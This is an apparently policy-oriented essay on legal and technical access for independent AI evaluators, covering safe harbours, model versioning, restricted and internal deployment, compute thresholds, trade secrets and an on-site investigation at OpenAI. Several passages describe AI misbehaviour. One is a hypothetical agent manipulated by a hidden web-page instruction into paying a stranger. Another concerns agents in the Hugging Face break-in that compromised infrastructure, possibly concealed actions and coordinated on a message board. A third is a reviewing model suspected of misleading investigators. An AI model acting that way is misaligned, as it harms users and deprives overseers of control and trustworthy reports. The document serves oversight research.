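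Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, examined the policies of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta, Midjourney and Cohere. They knew of accounts suspended during public-interest research at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney. They withheld most of the details to protect the researchers but described one case. An artist found that Midjourney's image generator had a "visual plagiarism problem", and the company repeatedly suspended the artist's account without warning or explanation. Opening new accounts cost hundreds of dollars because Midjourney gave no refunds and blocked credit cards and email addresses.

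Users had few ways to contest a company's decision to enforce a policy against them. Only Google and Inflection gave users any justification for these decisions, and Longpre and colleagues found evidence of an appeals process only at OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney. Several companies protected people who looked for traditional security flaws, such as a way into someone else's account, but most of these protections did not cover jailbreaks or tests of whether a model would produce hate speech. Meta and Anthropic also reserved "sole discretion" to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith, so they could withdraw the protection if the findings embarrassed them.

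According to Longpre and colleagues, some researchers responded by choosing milder topics or sharing their findings only with close contacts. This evidence comes from informal discussions among people who did carry out such research, so it cannot show how many others gave up. Longpre and colleagues also acknowledge that OpenAI often enforced its rules loosely. The uncertainty probably did more harm than the number of bans would suggest, because researchers couldn't know in advance which test would end a project.

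Researchers also face a smaller risk of being sued under US law. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets a company sue someone who accesses a computer without authorisation or goes beyond the access they were given. The Supreme Court narrowed the act in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), holding that a person does not break it merely by misusing information they are allowed to obtain. A researcher who only types forbidden questions into a paid account therefore has a decent defence. Someone who extracts hidden instructions or gets round a technical block has a weaker one, and few academics can afford to test it in court. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act also lets companies sue people who bypass technical protections on copyrighted works, although the government has exempted some security research.

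When the New York Times sued OpenAI over copyright, OpenAI sought to have claims dismissed in part by alleging that the newspaper's tests of its model amounted to hacking. Most graduate students, unlike the Times, don't have lawyers who can answer such an allegation.

### Where company policies stand now

Some policies have improved since then. OpenAI widened its safe harbour to cover academic research on model safety after it saw an early draft of the paper by Longpre and colleagues, though they still found its scope ambiguous. OpenAI and Anthropic have also signed up to the Code's promise not to retaliate, at least against admitted evaluators. The Code's five conditions leave less to a company's discretion than Anthropic's 2024 wording did. Anthropic now also describes several channels for reporting security vulnerabilities, which are useful but do not guarantee that the sender's account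 is safe.

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the public terms of AI companies' researcher access programmes as of December 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic both still applied their ordinary usage policies to admitted researchers, and neither disclosed its rules on what those researchers could publish. A researcher could therefore receive free credits to study safety and still be unsure whether a realistic test was allowed.

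### A company's promise and a statutory defence

Longpre and colleagues drafted two commitments for companies to adopt. Under the legal safe harbour, a company would not sue researchers who act in good faith and follow its rules for disclosing flaws, and it would treat their tests as authorised under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Under the technical safe harbour, it would make all reasonable efforts not to penalise their accounts, offer an appeal and restore accounts it had closed by mistake. In return, researchers would report flaws promptly, keep the details confidential for an agreed period (usually 90 days) and avoid harming other users.

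A statutory defence would let a researcher who was sued or prosecuted ask the court to dismiss the case by showing that the test met the conditions in the statute. The table compares the options.

| | Company's own promise | EU Code of Practice | Statutory defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is protected | Anyone who follows the company's rules | Evaluators admitted under Measure 3.5 | Anyone who meets the legal test |
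| Who can withdraw the protection | The company | The company, by leaving the Code | The legislature |
| Who judges the researcher's conduct | The company, unless it accepts outside review | The company, under the Commission's supervision | A court |
| Closed accounts | Covered if the company includes them | Covered as technical retaliation | Covered only if the law also restricts closures |
| Prosecution and lawsuits by others | Not prevented | Not prevented | Can be covered |

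A company can promise to protect researchers right away, whereas a statute may take years to pass. A court might hold the company to that promise for tests done while it was in force. But the company can change its policy before the next study begins, and its promise doesn't bind prosecutors or a third party whose copyrighted work appears in the model's output. The lack of protection from prosecution matters most for tests that may be illegal, such as checking whether an image generator will produce child sexual abuse material. Longpre and colleagues think protection from criminal charges may have to be written into statute to be guaranteed. The US Justice Department announced in 2022 that good-faith security research should not be charged, but a later administration can change that policy, and testing a model for bias or misinformation may not count as security research.

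A company's easiest way to retaliate against a researcher is to close their account, and most academics are more likely to face this than a lawsuit. A defence in court does little to help in that case. As well as protecting researchers from lawsuits, the law should therefore forbid companies from closing accounts because of protected research and give researchers a quick, independent appeal.

Developers fairly object that when a request arrives, they can't tell a biosecurity researcher from someone who wants to make a weapon. Longpre and colleagues reply that the protection depends on how the person behaves, which a court or reviewer can judge afterwards, so malicious users gain nothing from it. This reply is convincing for a test that tricks a chatbot into insulting people, but much less so if the model's answer could help someone cause a disaster, because a later judgment would come too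 late to prevent it.

Advance approval makes more sense for such tests, and Longpre and colleagues propose a way to do it without letting the company choose the researchers. Universities or other trusted bodies would vet researchers and give them access through the bodies' own API keys, codes that identify who is sending a request, so the developer could trace any misuse to the body responsible. The University of Michigan already plays a similar role for Meta's social media data. Companies could weaken the scheme by accepting only a few partners, so a statute would have to let a public authority choose them.

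### Who can withdraw access

A right to start a study is worth little if someone else can stop it. Adan and colleagues studied this problem in 12 African evaluation projects from 2022 to 2025. They asked who designed each evaluation and, separately, who controlled the computing power, data, funding and model access it needed. They then judged how freely the African participants could choose their targets, run and repeat their tests, and publish.

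Masakhane, an African research community, designed Uhura, a set of test questions in six African languages, and published the results. The team tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic through the companies' own services, and either company could have ended that access. OpenAI covered part of the testing with free credits, and several co-authors worked there. Adan and colleagues therefore rate the project's independence as partial, though they found no sign of interference.

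No project in the sample that controlled only its design had more than partial independence. The two projects with high independence also controlled their resources. One used a foundation grant to pay for computing, and the other relied mostly on university hardware and paid cloud services. Adan and colleagues acknowledge that this result follows partly from their definitions, which count the ability to run and repeat tests as part of independence. One of the two projects trained speech recognition models, the other adapted existing language models, and neither evaluated a closed frontier model. They show that researchers can be independent at modest cost if they can run the model themselves, which developers of closed models don't allow.

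None of the projects' access programmes renewed automatically. Researchers had to apply again for each project or each batch of credits, and approval was often at the provider's discretion. One set of tests in 17 African languages depended on five short-term sources of support. A team in that position can publish a good study of one model but may be unable to repeat it on the next, which would give regulators the comparison over time that they often need most.

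Public bodies can depend on others in the same way. In a joint exercise by government AI institutes in 2025, Kenya's institute wrote ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation. Singapore's institute ran them on its own platform and led the analysis. The automated scoring disagreed with human reviewers most often in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kenyan staff were well placed to notice errors in Kiswahili but had little control over the scoring tool. The published records do not show whether Kenya wanted to run the tests itself, and it may have agreed to this division of work.

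Adan and colleagues recommend that developers offer renewable access for several years at a time, including access to model internals where an evaluation requires it. They address this to companies, which could still cut a programme when money is short or a finding is unwelcome. Article 40 has a stronger rule that a law on AI models could include. Only the coordinator can formally end an approved platform researcher's status, and only after an investigation finds that the researcher no longer meets the criteria and the researcher has had a chance to respond. An AI developer would also need the power to suspend access immediately in an emergency, such as a stolen API key, but should then have to justify the suspension to the authority within days.

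## Whether access rules survive changes in how models are released

A right of access can lose its value even if the law doesn't change, because developers keep changing how they release models. Most access duties begin when a developer "deploys" a model or puts it on the market. In 2026, however, developers offered some of their strongest models only to selected partners and kept others for internal use. Anthropic also withdrew two models on the day it received a government order.

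Suppose a statute required developers to "give approved researchers API access to each deployed model." This would be mostly generous for a model that anyone can buy through an API. But the duty could fail for models released in other ways, because the words "API", "deployed" and "model" fit only some forms of release.

### A model sold through a public API

The access clause works best for models offered as a hosted service. The developer must give an approved researcher an account, and the researcher can start testing the same day as any customer. But the "model" being tested is a service made up of weights, standing instructions, safety filters, settings and hardware, and the developer can change any of these without changing the product's name.

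Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, give this problem a formal definition. Let r(i; c) be the configuration that someone reaches by using the name i in circumstances c, such as a particular day, country or type of account. The name is stable over a set of circumstances C if:

r(i; c) is the same configuration for every c in C

A finding about a model applies in other circumstances only if the model's name still refers to the same system. For example, if a developer tries a new filter on half its users, two researchers who test a model under the same name on the same afternoon may be testing different systems.

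OpenAI's API returns a code that is meant to identify the configuration behind each answer. Ristea and Mavroudis collected 69,600 observations of this code for six model names over two months. They found no name stable enough to rely on, even among those that include a date to mark a fixed version. This does not mean that the models' behaviour kept changing, since a new code may reflect only a change of hardware, but an outsider cannot tell which new codes reflect a change in behaviour.

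In April 2025, an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o unusually agreeable, and the company reversed it within four days. The model's name stayed the same, so a researcher who had measured its tendency to flatter users a week earlier could not tell from the name whether the result still held.

A drafter could fix the clause by adding: "The developer shall give each configuration its own identifier and keep it available until approved studies of it end." The law would have to list the changes that create a new configuration, such as new weights, instructions, filters or tools. Otherwise, every server replacement would also count as a new configuration.

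Ristea and Mavroudis suggest two ways to check that a developer is serving the version it claims. The developer's servers can produce cryptographic proof of what they are running, or an outsider can send the same prompts regularly and watch for changes in the answers. The second method needs no help from the developer, but a developer that knows the prompts could tune a new version to answer them as the old one did. A law could require the cryptographic proof and let researchers run their own checks on it.

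### Restricted release

Anthropic announced its model Mythos in April 2026. The model had strong hacking abilities, and Anthropic at first offered it only to a small group of trusted customers, according to the law firm Bristows' analysis, *Anthropic suspends access to Fable and Mythos models* (2026). OpenAI also restricted the release of GPT-5.5-Cyber that spring. On June 26, it limited GPT-5.6 to a few trusted partners at the US government's request. The government reportedly approved a broad launch 12 days later, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026).

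Under the hypothetical clause, a developer could argue that it has not "deployed" a model until the public can buy it. Researchers would then have no right to study a model that banks or software companies already rely on. A twelve-day gap in access would do little harm, but some models stay restricted for much longer.

The FRONTIER Act, a July bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, handles this better. Under the bill, a developer deploys a model when it makes it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software, so one customer is enough. The definition excludes supplying a model to someone mainly to develop or evaluate it, similar to the research exemption in the Illinois act.

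The exclusion also creates a loophole. Suppose a developer gives a model to 40 companies, which use it to find flaws in their own software and tell the developer how well the model works. Because the companies are both using and evaluating the model, the developer could call the programme a test, and a regulator would have to prove that testing was not its "primary purpose".

A developer that admits it has deployed a model may still be able to keep the details private. The FRONTIER Act requires a public report on each new model by the day of deployment, but the developer can defer it if the release is confidential for reasons of security or national security. The developer must then send the report to the Under Secretary instead, and need not publish it until it first deploys the model without those confidentiality terms. The bill sets no time limit on the deferral, so the public might never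 see a report on a model that stays restricted until its retirement, and researchers can hardly apply to study a model they don't know exists.

Congress could fix this by limiting each deferral to, say, six months and requiring the developer to disclose publicly at least that the model exists and what kind of risk is involved. The invented clause needs a different trigger: "from the day anyone outside the developer first uses the model for a purpose other than testing it." The June executive order already has a similar trigger, because its period of government access comes before the developer shares a model with other trusted partners, whether or not the model is ever released publicly.

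Developers often restrict a model because it is dangerous, so they can fairly object to admitting every approved academic. A parity rule would address much of this objection by letting developers hold researchers to the same security terms as their partners, but no stricter ones. If a bank can use the model remotely, a university laboratory with equally good security could too.

### Internal deployment

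A model that is only used inside the company is probably not "deployed" under the invented clause, so researchers would have no access to it. But the developer may use it to write code, run experiments or test other models, and an accident can harm people outside the company even if the model is never released.

The AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) shows how easily a law tied to a model's release can miss incidents that happen before it. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the bill in July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a developer to slow or shut down a powerful AI system, but it covers only systems offered to third parties and excludes incidents during structured testing. The Hugging Face break-in began during a test with an unreleased model (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Ted Lieu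 Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill*, 2026), so the bill might not have covered the incident that led to it.

Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced the American AI Security Act in November. It would require developers to give the NSA access before they first release a model or deploy it after a substantial modification, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. The NSA would have 30 days to evaluate the model, with a possible 30-day extension. This is more time than most outside evaluators get, but the bill has a similar limit because a developer could use the model internally for a year before those 30 days began.

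The FRONTIER Act has a different scope for each duty:

| Duty in the July bill | Who has it | Confidential release | Ordinary release | Internal use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public report on a new model | Every frontier developer | Can be deferred | Due by the day of release | Not covered |
| Yearly audit against the developer's framework | Large developers | Covered | Covered | Covered where the framework deals with it |
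| Confidential summaries of risk from internal use | Large developers | Not covered | Not covered | Every three months, or on an agreed schedule |
| Assessment by a licensed verifier | Very large developers | Covered | Covered | Covered |

A licensed verifier could therefore examine an internal model that the public didn't know about. This is sensible, since the verifier works under confidentiality rules and a leak of the strongest unreleased model could be disastrous. But independent researchers would have nothing to read, because the summaries are confidential and the public report is required only when a model is deployed. The verifier's redacted report might be the first public sign of a problem.

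Lawmakers noticed the wider gap after the break-in. Kelley (2026) reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* that Representative Suhas Subramanyam pushed to add model containment rules to the FRONTIER Act. Such rules could make an escape less likely, but they would not by themselves let outsiders study a model that escaped. The SAFE AI Act goes further on access because its government evaluators would test models before both internal and external deployment, according to Hashim and colleagues.

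To repair the invented clause, a drafter should add: "Where only the developer uses a model, a public authority or licensed verifier shall have access to it." The duty should not cover every experimental version, since a company may produce hundreds. The Massachusetts Senate's test, which covers internal models materially more capable than the released ones, would keep the number manageable. Academics could get access to the same version once the developer released it, or sooner on the developer's premises if the authority needed their expertise.

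### An agent built from several models and tools

A travel agent product might use a large model to plan the trip, a smaller one to read web pages, a filter to block suspicious requests, and a payment tool to buy the tickets. If a web page contains a hidden instruction to send money to a stranger, the small model could copy the instruction into its summary, the large model could follow it, and the filter could let the payment through because it looks like a hotel deposit.

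The invented clause would let a researcher test the large model and probably the small one, if the law covers small models. Each may look harmless when tested separately. The researcher would have no right to examine the tools, the standing instructions or the rules that decide which model handles each task, although the failure came from how these parts worked together. The break-in at Hugging Face also involved an agent built on OpenAI's models, not a model answering questions on its own.

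Replacing "model" with "system" helps, but the law must then define where the system ends. A company that builds an agent may license the planning model from one developer and the payment tool from another, and may not have the right to give outsiders access to either. A workable rule would be: "The provider shall give access to the complete system as customers use it, and shall identify any part that it does not control." Researchers could then ask the other companies for access to their parts, and the law could require those companies to cooperate if they are frontier developers.

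Agents also act in the world, so an agent tested on the ordinary product could buy real tickets or break into a real server. The provider would need to supply a test environment with dummy accounts and fake money. An API that returns only text would not be enough, even if the provider called it access to the agent.

The FRONTIER Act partly accommodates agents. A licensed verifier gets access to "systems", and a model can count as deployed when it is combined with other software. But the bill's definition of catastrophic risk excludes harm that a frontier model causes together with other software if the model did not materially contribute to it. A developer could blame a tool or filter for a failure and argue that the risk falls outside the bill. Evaluators would often have to test the whole system to check that claim.

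### Open weights

When a developer publishes a model's weights, API access matters much less. Researchers can run their own copy, examine its activations and fine-tune it without needing an account that the developer could close. They can also record the weights file's cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from its contents, so that others can check they have the same weights.

Read literally, the clause would still make the developer build an API even if it only meant to publish the model's weights. The API would cost money and give many researchers less access than the weights already do. The clause also doesn't cover things these researchers still lack, such as training data, the developer's test results and earlier versions of the model. Large models need data-centre hardware, as Bristows notes, so publishing the weights of a very large one helps a well-funded laboratory far more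 than a student.

A better rule would treat publishing the weights as satisfying the duty to provide model access, but not the duty to provide documents and computing support. The computing support could be modest, perhaps an allowance on the developer's own servers for projects that an authority has approved.

The developer should also have to say how the public weights differ from the version in its own products, because the two may have different safeguards. Other companies also host altered copies under the original name, for example with the weights stored less precisely to save memory. A finding about one copy may not apply to another. The original developer has little control over copies it does not host, so the host should be responsible for giving researchers access to them.

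### Retired models

The hypothetical clause covers each "deployed" model, so the right of access to a model ends on the day the developer retires it. A researcher halfway through an experiment can't finish it, and nobody else can check the results already published. A developer could retire a model early because of an embarrassing finding, though it would usually have ordinary commercial reasons too.

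It is hard to study how models change when the old ones are no longer available. Suppose one team finds in 2026 that a model deceives its users in 8% of tests, and another finds in 2028 that its successor does so in 3%. The improvement may be real, or the second team may have used an easier test. The simplest way to find out is to run the new test on the old model, which is possible only if someone has kept it.

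The FRONTIER Act would require developers to keep records about their models, but not necessarily the models themselves. Large developers would have to keep each unredacted audit report for as long as they deploy a frontier model, plus five years. Very large developers and their verifiers would also have to keep assessment reports and supporting materials for at least five years. Neither requirement covers a model's weights unless a regulator treats them as supporting material. An investigator in 2031 could therefore read that a model had passed its assessment but be unable to test it again.

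Storing a model costs far less than running it. A model with a trillion weights at two bytes each takes up about two terabytes, which fits on a single drive, while offering it through an API means keeping expensive chips ready for requests. The law can therefore require developers to store retired models without keeping them running: "The developer shall keep each retired model for three years and restore it for an approved study within 20 working days." The rule should also cover the standing instructions, filters and serving software, because the weights alone would not reproduce the system people used.

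Storing a retired model creates a security risk because someone could steal the weights. But developers may well keep old weights for their own purposes, and a retired model without an API is easier to protect than one that thousands of customers use. For an especially dangerous model, the regulator could allow the developer to delete the weights after the final safety investigation.

### The June 2026 withdrawal

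Models can also become unavailable without the developer choosing to retire them. On June 12, 2026, Anthropic received a US export-control directive that barred all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled both models for all customers the same day. The directive gave no specific details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

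CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) makes clear that the directive did not order a general shutdown. But the ban took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check every user, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (2026). American researchers therefore lost access along with everyone else.

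Constellation Research's *Anthropic starts to restore Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* reports that Anthropic reopened Mythos 5 to a group of US organisations on June 26. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Twelve weekdays had passed, more than half the 20-business-day minimum that Charnock and colleagues recommend for an evaluation.

The invented clause would not have helped. A developer can argue that a disabled model is no longer deployed, and even a clearer clause could not make the developer break an export-control order. A state law cannot override a valid federal order, and an American company that broke the order to comply with an EU law would face penalties at home. Most researchers had no claim under their contracts either. Bristows notes that AI companies' standard terms often allow the companies to suspend a service when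 the law requires it, and often treat government orders as events beyond the companies' control.

Congress could still reduce the damage by providing that "An order that bars some users does not end the duty towards approved researchers whom it does not bar." Approved researchers have already proved who they are, so the developer could keep serving those whom the order does not bar. The authority would need to record each researcher's nationality. Universities might dislike this, but it would have kept American teams from losing nearly three weeks. Only the government can exempt foreign researchers, so the statute should require it to decide on requests for research exemptions within a few days.

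The time limit for a study should also pause during a withdrawal. The model may still be different when it returns. Anthropic added safeguards before the government lifted the controls, so a researcher who had measured how often Fable 5 refused harmful requests in early June might have had to start again in July. A preserved copy of the June version would have let the researcher compare the two versions, once the government allowed it.

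The European Commission has proposed a Cloud and AI Development Act, partly so that the EU's access to important AI does not depend on foreign governments. Its main tools are support for European research, computing capacity and public purchasing. These could help Europe build its own models, but European researchers would still need access to Fable 5 to study how it behaves.

### The threshold of 10²⁶ operations

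An access duty also fails if the law does not cover the model. The July FRONTIER Act applies only to models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, counting the original training and any later fine-tuning or other substantial modification. Training compute has the advantage that a regulator can measure it before anyone has tested the model. But developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing, so equally capable models may fall below the threshold.

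Suppose, as an invented example, that a model able to plan a serious cyberattack takes 4 × 10²⁶ operations to train in 2026, and that better methods halve the requirement every year. After t years, training an equally capable model takes:

4 × 10²⁶ ÷ 2ᵗ operations

By 2028, training a model as dangerous as the one from 2026 takes 10²⁶ operations, which is no longer above the threshold. A developer could then train such a model without any duty to give auditors or verifiers access. If the required compute keeps halving each year, the equivalent of a model that takes C operations to train today falls outside the law after log₂(C ÷ 10²⁶) years. That is only about 3.3 years even for a model that starts at ten times the threshold.

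The leading developers will probably remain covered, because they tend to use efficiency gains to build stronger models. The models that are no longer covered will mostly match abilities that were at the frontier a few years earlier. This would be reassuring only if society had adapted to those abilities by then, because a model that can help someone make a pathogen does not become less dangerous when a better one is released.

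A developer might also stay below the threshold through distillation, or training a small model on a large model's answers. The bill's definition does not expressly count the computing used to produce those answers. It also does not count the computing a model uses while answering, although some models do much better on hard problems when they use more of it.

The bill lets the Under Secretary raise the threshold but not lower it. The Under Secretary must review it at least every two years, but only to decide whether an increase is warranted. This is odd because the bill also tells the Under Secretary to set a threshold that covers the models presenting catastrophic risk, taking better algorithms into account. If better algorithms made smaller models dangerous, the Under Secretary could not lower the threshold to cover them.

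As computing gets cheaper, more companies will cross a fixed threshold, including some whose models pose little danger. The bill lets an official raise the threshold in response, but not lower it. The July summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan describes this power as a way to reach the developers whose activities present catastrophic risk. Companies can also plan more easily if they know that an official cannot suddenly bring them under the law. But the bill has no remedy for dangerous models that fall below the threshold as methods improve.

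The same problem affects the financial thresholds. A company counts as a "large" developer, and so needs an auditor, only if it has spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years and earned more than $50 million. A company that developed a model with a dangerous ability for $900 million would escape the audit even if the model took more than 10²⁶ operations. The Under Secretary could also raise these amounts but not lower them.

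Other definitions fail in different ways. The AI Kill Switch Act covers only systems that cost more than $100 million to train at US cloud prices, so a fall in prices would exclude an equally powerful system. According to Broadband Breakfast, an operator offering the system to others must also have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. A strict reading of that requirement would exclude every new system during its first months on the market.

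The administration's voluntary framework reportedly covers models that match or exceed the most advanced ones available at the time. It covers more models as training becomes more efficient, because coverage doesn't depend on how a model was trained. But a dangerous model would no longer be covered once more advanced ones appeared, even if its own abilities hadn't changed.

The best way to fix the FRONTIER Act would be to keep its general threshold and let the Under Secretary add individual models by name, as the European AI Office can. The Under Secretary could publish evidence that the model has a dangerous ability and let the developer appeal quickly. The law could then cover an efficient model that fell below the threshold but needed testing, and small companies would not have to worry about a lower threshold for everyone. A periodic review of the definition would also be more useful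 if the official conducting it could act on the findings, whichever way they pointed.

### Three ways to draft the duty

The invented clause specifies access through an API. A drafter can instead specify the purpose access must serve, such as "access adequate to test the risk under study", or direct a regulator to work out the details. The choice affects how easily companies can plan, how well the rule works as release methods change, and how a reluctant developer might avoid it.

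| | Name the channel | Name the function | Delegate the detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty | High from the first day | Low until guidance or court rulings explain "adequate" | Low at first, then high once the regulator has issued rules |
| Durability | Poor, because a new form of release may not use the channel | Good, because the purpose still applies to a new product | Good if the regulator updates its rules |
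| Room for evasion | Offer the model another way, or provide a very slow API | Dispute what is adequate until the model is out of date | Lobby for weak rules, or challenge them in court |

A law that names the form of access, such as an API, makes violations easier to prove for researchers with little money. If the law requires an API and the developer provides none, a student can prove the breach with one failed request. Proving that access was "inadequate" may take experts and lawyers. But an API requirement helps little when the model is restricted or the product is an agent, and developers choose which kind of product to build.

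How well a rule based on function works depends heavily on who settles disputes and how quickly. If a developer offered a researcher extra queries instead of activations, a court could take a year to decide whether that was adequate, and the developer might have replaced the model twice by then.

Delegation can produce more precise rules than a legislature would write, as it did with the Commission's July 2026 regulation on access under the EU's AI Act. American drafters would have to delegate in clear terms, because courts have not deferred to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute since the Supreme Court decided *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). A developer could challenge any access rule that went beyond the statute's text.

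The regulator also has to publish its rules. According to the Center for American Progress, the Trump administration reportedly finished its voluntary framework in early August and declined to release it, so outsiders cannot tell which models it covers or what access it gives. Delegating to a regulator that keeps its rules secret has the drawbacks of a vague statute, and outsiders also cannot argue about the wording because they cannot see it.

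None of the three approaches repairs the invented clause by itself. "Adequate access to each deployed model" still leaves out internal and retired models, because the fault there lies in "deployed". A regulator with power to define only the means of access could not fix that either. The drafter has to decide separately what the duty covers, when it begins and ends, and how the developer must provide access. A stronger version of the clause, also invented, might read:

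> A developer shall let approved researchers test each covered system by means adequate for the approved study. The duty begins when anyone outside the developer first uses the system for a purpose other than testing it, and ends three years after the developer withdraws it. The schedule lists the minimum means of access. The regulator may add to the schedule and shall publish each addition.

A separate provision would give a public authority or licensed verifier access to internal models. The definition of "covered system" would include the tools and instructions around a model. The schedule would list items such as a stable version, a test environment for agents and restoration of retired models.

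This version is longer and would cost developers more. Developers could still dispute what is adequate, so the regulator should be able to settle disputes within days, and the developer should have to provide everything in the schedule in the meantime. The schedule would apply even if the regulator never added to it, whereas the FRONTIER Act's duty to hire a verifier does not take effect until the first licence is issued.

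## Trade secrets, security and the right to publish

Every law that requires access to a model gives outsiders something they could leak, steal or misuse. The law can reduce this risk by controlling where evaluators work, what they can take away and what they can publish. But these controls slow evaluators down and leave them with less evidence, and a developer can use them to hide an embarrassing result.

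### What developers stand to lose

A trade secret is information that is valuable because competitors don't have it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. A model's weights are probably a developer's most valuable secret, since a thief who copies them has the finished model and can remove its safeguards. Training methods and data would help a rival build a similar model. An attacker may learn from test results which safeguards fail.

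The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, has mapped which kinds of access create which risks. Its report, *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), drew on three workshops and consultations with 39 experts, including some from AI companies. Google supported the project. The table gives some of the report's ratings for closed models. "High" means an attack would be much harder without this kind of access, "medium" means the access helps an attacker but is not the main route, and "low" means it helps only indirectly. A dash means there is no rating.

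| What the evaluator can reach | Theft of the model | Rebuilding it from its methods | Tampering | Bypassing safeguards | Accidental leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries and answers | Medium | Low | – | High | Low |
| Weights and activations, to read | High | Medium | – | Medium | High |
| Weights and safety controls, to change | Medium | – | High | High | Medium |
| Training data | – | High | Medium | Low | High |
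| Test results | – | Medium | Low | Medium | High |
| Computing infrastructure | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | Medium |

Hurel and colleagues call the ratings indicative, and many of their real-world examples do not involve evaluators. The closest example is Meta's LLaMA, whose full weights appeared on BitTorrent, a public file-sharing network, after Meta gave the model to approved researchers in 2023. The leak is a good reason not to hand out copies of weights, but it matters much less for researchers who use a model on the developer's servers.

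The ratings also don't measure how much risk one more evaluator adds. Queries rate "high" for bypassing safeguards, but anyone with a paid account can try the same thing on a released model. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* points out that outsiders can also use an ordinary API to work out features of a model or extract some of its training data. Developers already accept these risks from their customers, so a law should be strictest about access that customers don't have, such as the weights or a version without safeguards.

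Stolen login details and accounts that stay open after the work ends make the other risks worse at every level of access. Hurel and colleagues recommend inexpensive remedies: hardware security keys, credentials that expire automatically and a checklist for closing accounts. To guard against theft, they recommend systems that prevent files from leaving, security screening of staff and logs of each session. Evaluators who discover a dangerous ability would have to tell the developer within a fixed number of hours, and good-faith research would have legal protection.

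They make the developer responsible for the technical measures and both sides for most of the other measures. A statute could adopt this division, so that a developer could not refuse access on the grounds that it had never built a safe way to provide it.

Session logs can also reveal an evaluator's plans to the developer, which is why the European Commission can order the developer to turn logging off. Where the law allows logs, an independent custodian could hold them and open them only if a leak is suspected.

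### Three ways to protect secrets

In an on-site review, evaluators work in the developer's offices on its equipment. METR and Redwood Research each sent a researcher to OpenAI for a pilot between July 21 and August 11, 2026. They could examine internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. OpenAI had them accompanied, and the devices it issued them stayed in the building, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

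These precautions make copying difficult, so a company may agree to show more than it would online. But evaluators have to travel, may be unable to use their own software, and lose access when they go home. Other researchers can't easily repeat the work. A law that offered only on-site review would mostly serve groups that can afford to keep staff near the developer's offices.

A secure remote environment lets evaluators run their analysis and take away only the results. Hurel and colleagues recommend trusted execution environments, protected areas of a processor that stop other software from reading what runs inside them. A researcher in another country could use such a system to study a model's activations without receiving a copy of the weights. But the developer has to build it, and the researcher can use only the tools it supports. If someone checks every result before release, the results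 of a ten-minute experiment may take days to arrive.

Staged access starts with simple queries and adds deeper access for evaluators who need it and pass further checks. This keeps most people away from the most sensitive material. But evaluators may need deeper access to find the evidence that would justify it, for example when looking for a backdoor. The level of access should therefore depend on the question under study, not on what the evaluator has already found.

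For most academic work, a secure remote environment is the best default because it takes up the least of researchers' time and lets others repeat the experiment. On-site review makes more sense for internal documents and unreleased models.

### The outside investigation at OpenAI

The investigation of the Hugging Face break-in is the fullest public example of on-site review on a company's terms. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, describe what they found and what they could not examine.

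OpenAI first invited them for two days, starting on July 29, then asked them back twice, for a total of six days. They could read the agents' logs only in OpenAI's offices and stayed until 10 each night, according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. They took no payment, but OpenAI gave them free use of a model to analyse the data. They estimate they used about $400,000 of credits.

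The two sides agreed on seven questions:

- Which models took part, and did OpenAI intend them for release?
- What instructions did the agents have?
- What did the agents do, and in what order?
- How did their reasoning develop?
- Did they try to conceal their actions?
- Did they work together?
- Did the test they were taking contribute to their behaviour?

OpenAI asked for the last question. The other six resemble questions that METR had already proposed for such investigations, so the company did not simply impose its own agenda. But the agreement did not cover how training had produced the behaviour, whether the agents would have done something worse, how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or whether its planned fixes were adequate.

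It also ended the period under study on July 13, although the compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure continued after that date. Redwood's chief executive, Buck Shlegeris, told the newspaper that the investigation covered "arguably not even the most important parts" of what happened.

For the first two visits, the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had assembled by searching for signs of the intrusion. They got a much fuller set of 1,196 on the third visit, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used a shared message board. Cotra said they learned how the agents organised themselves only on their last day, so a report written after the planned two days would have missed this.

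Many transcripts were too long for three people to read, so the team relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the incident. These agents often accepted the viewpoint of the agents they reviewed and made errors that the team was slow to catch. The team also couldn't rule out that Sol had deliberately misled them. A law could let investigators bring an unrelated model into the developer's secure environment as a check.

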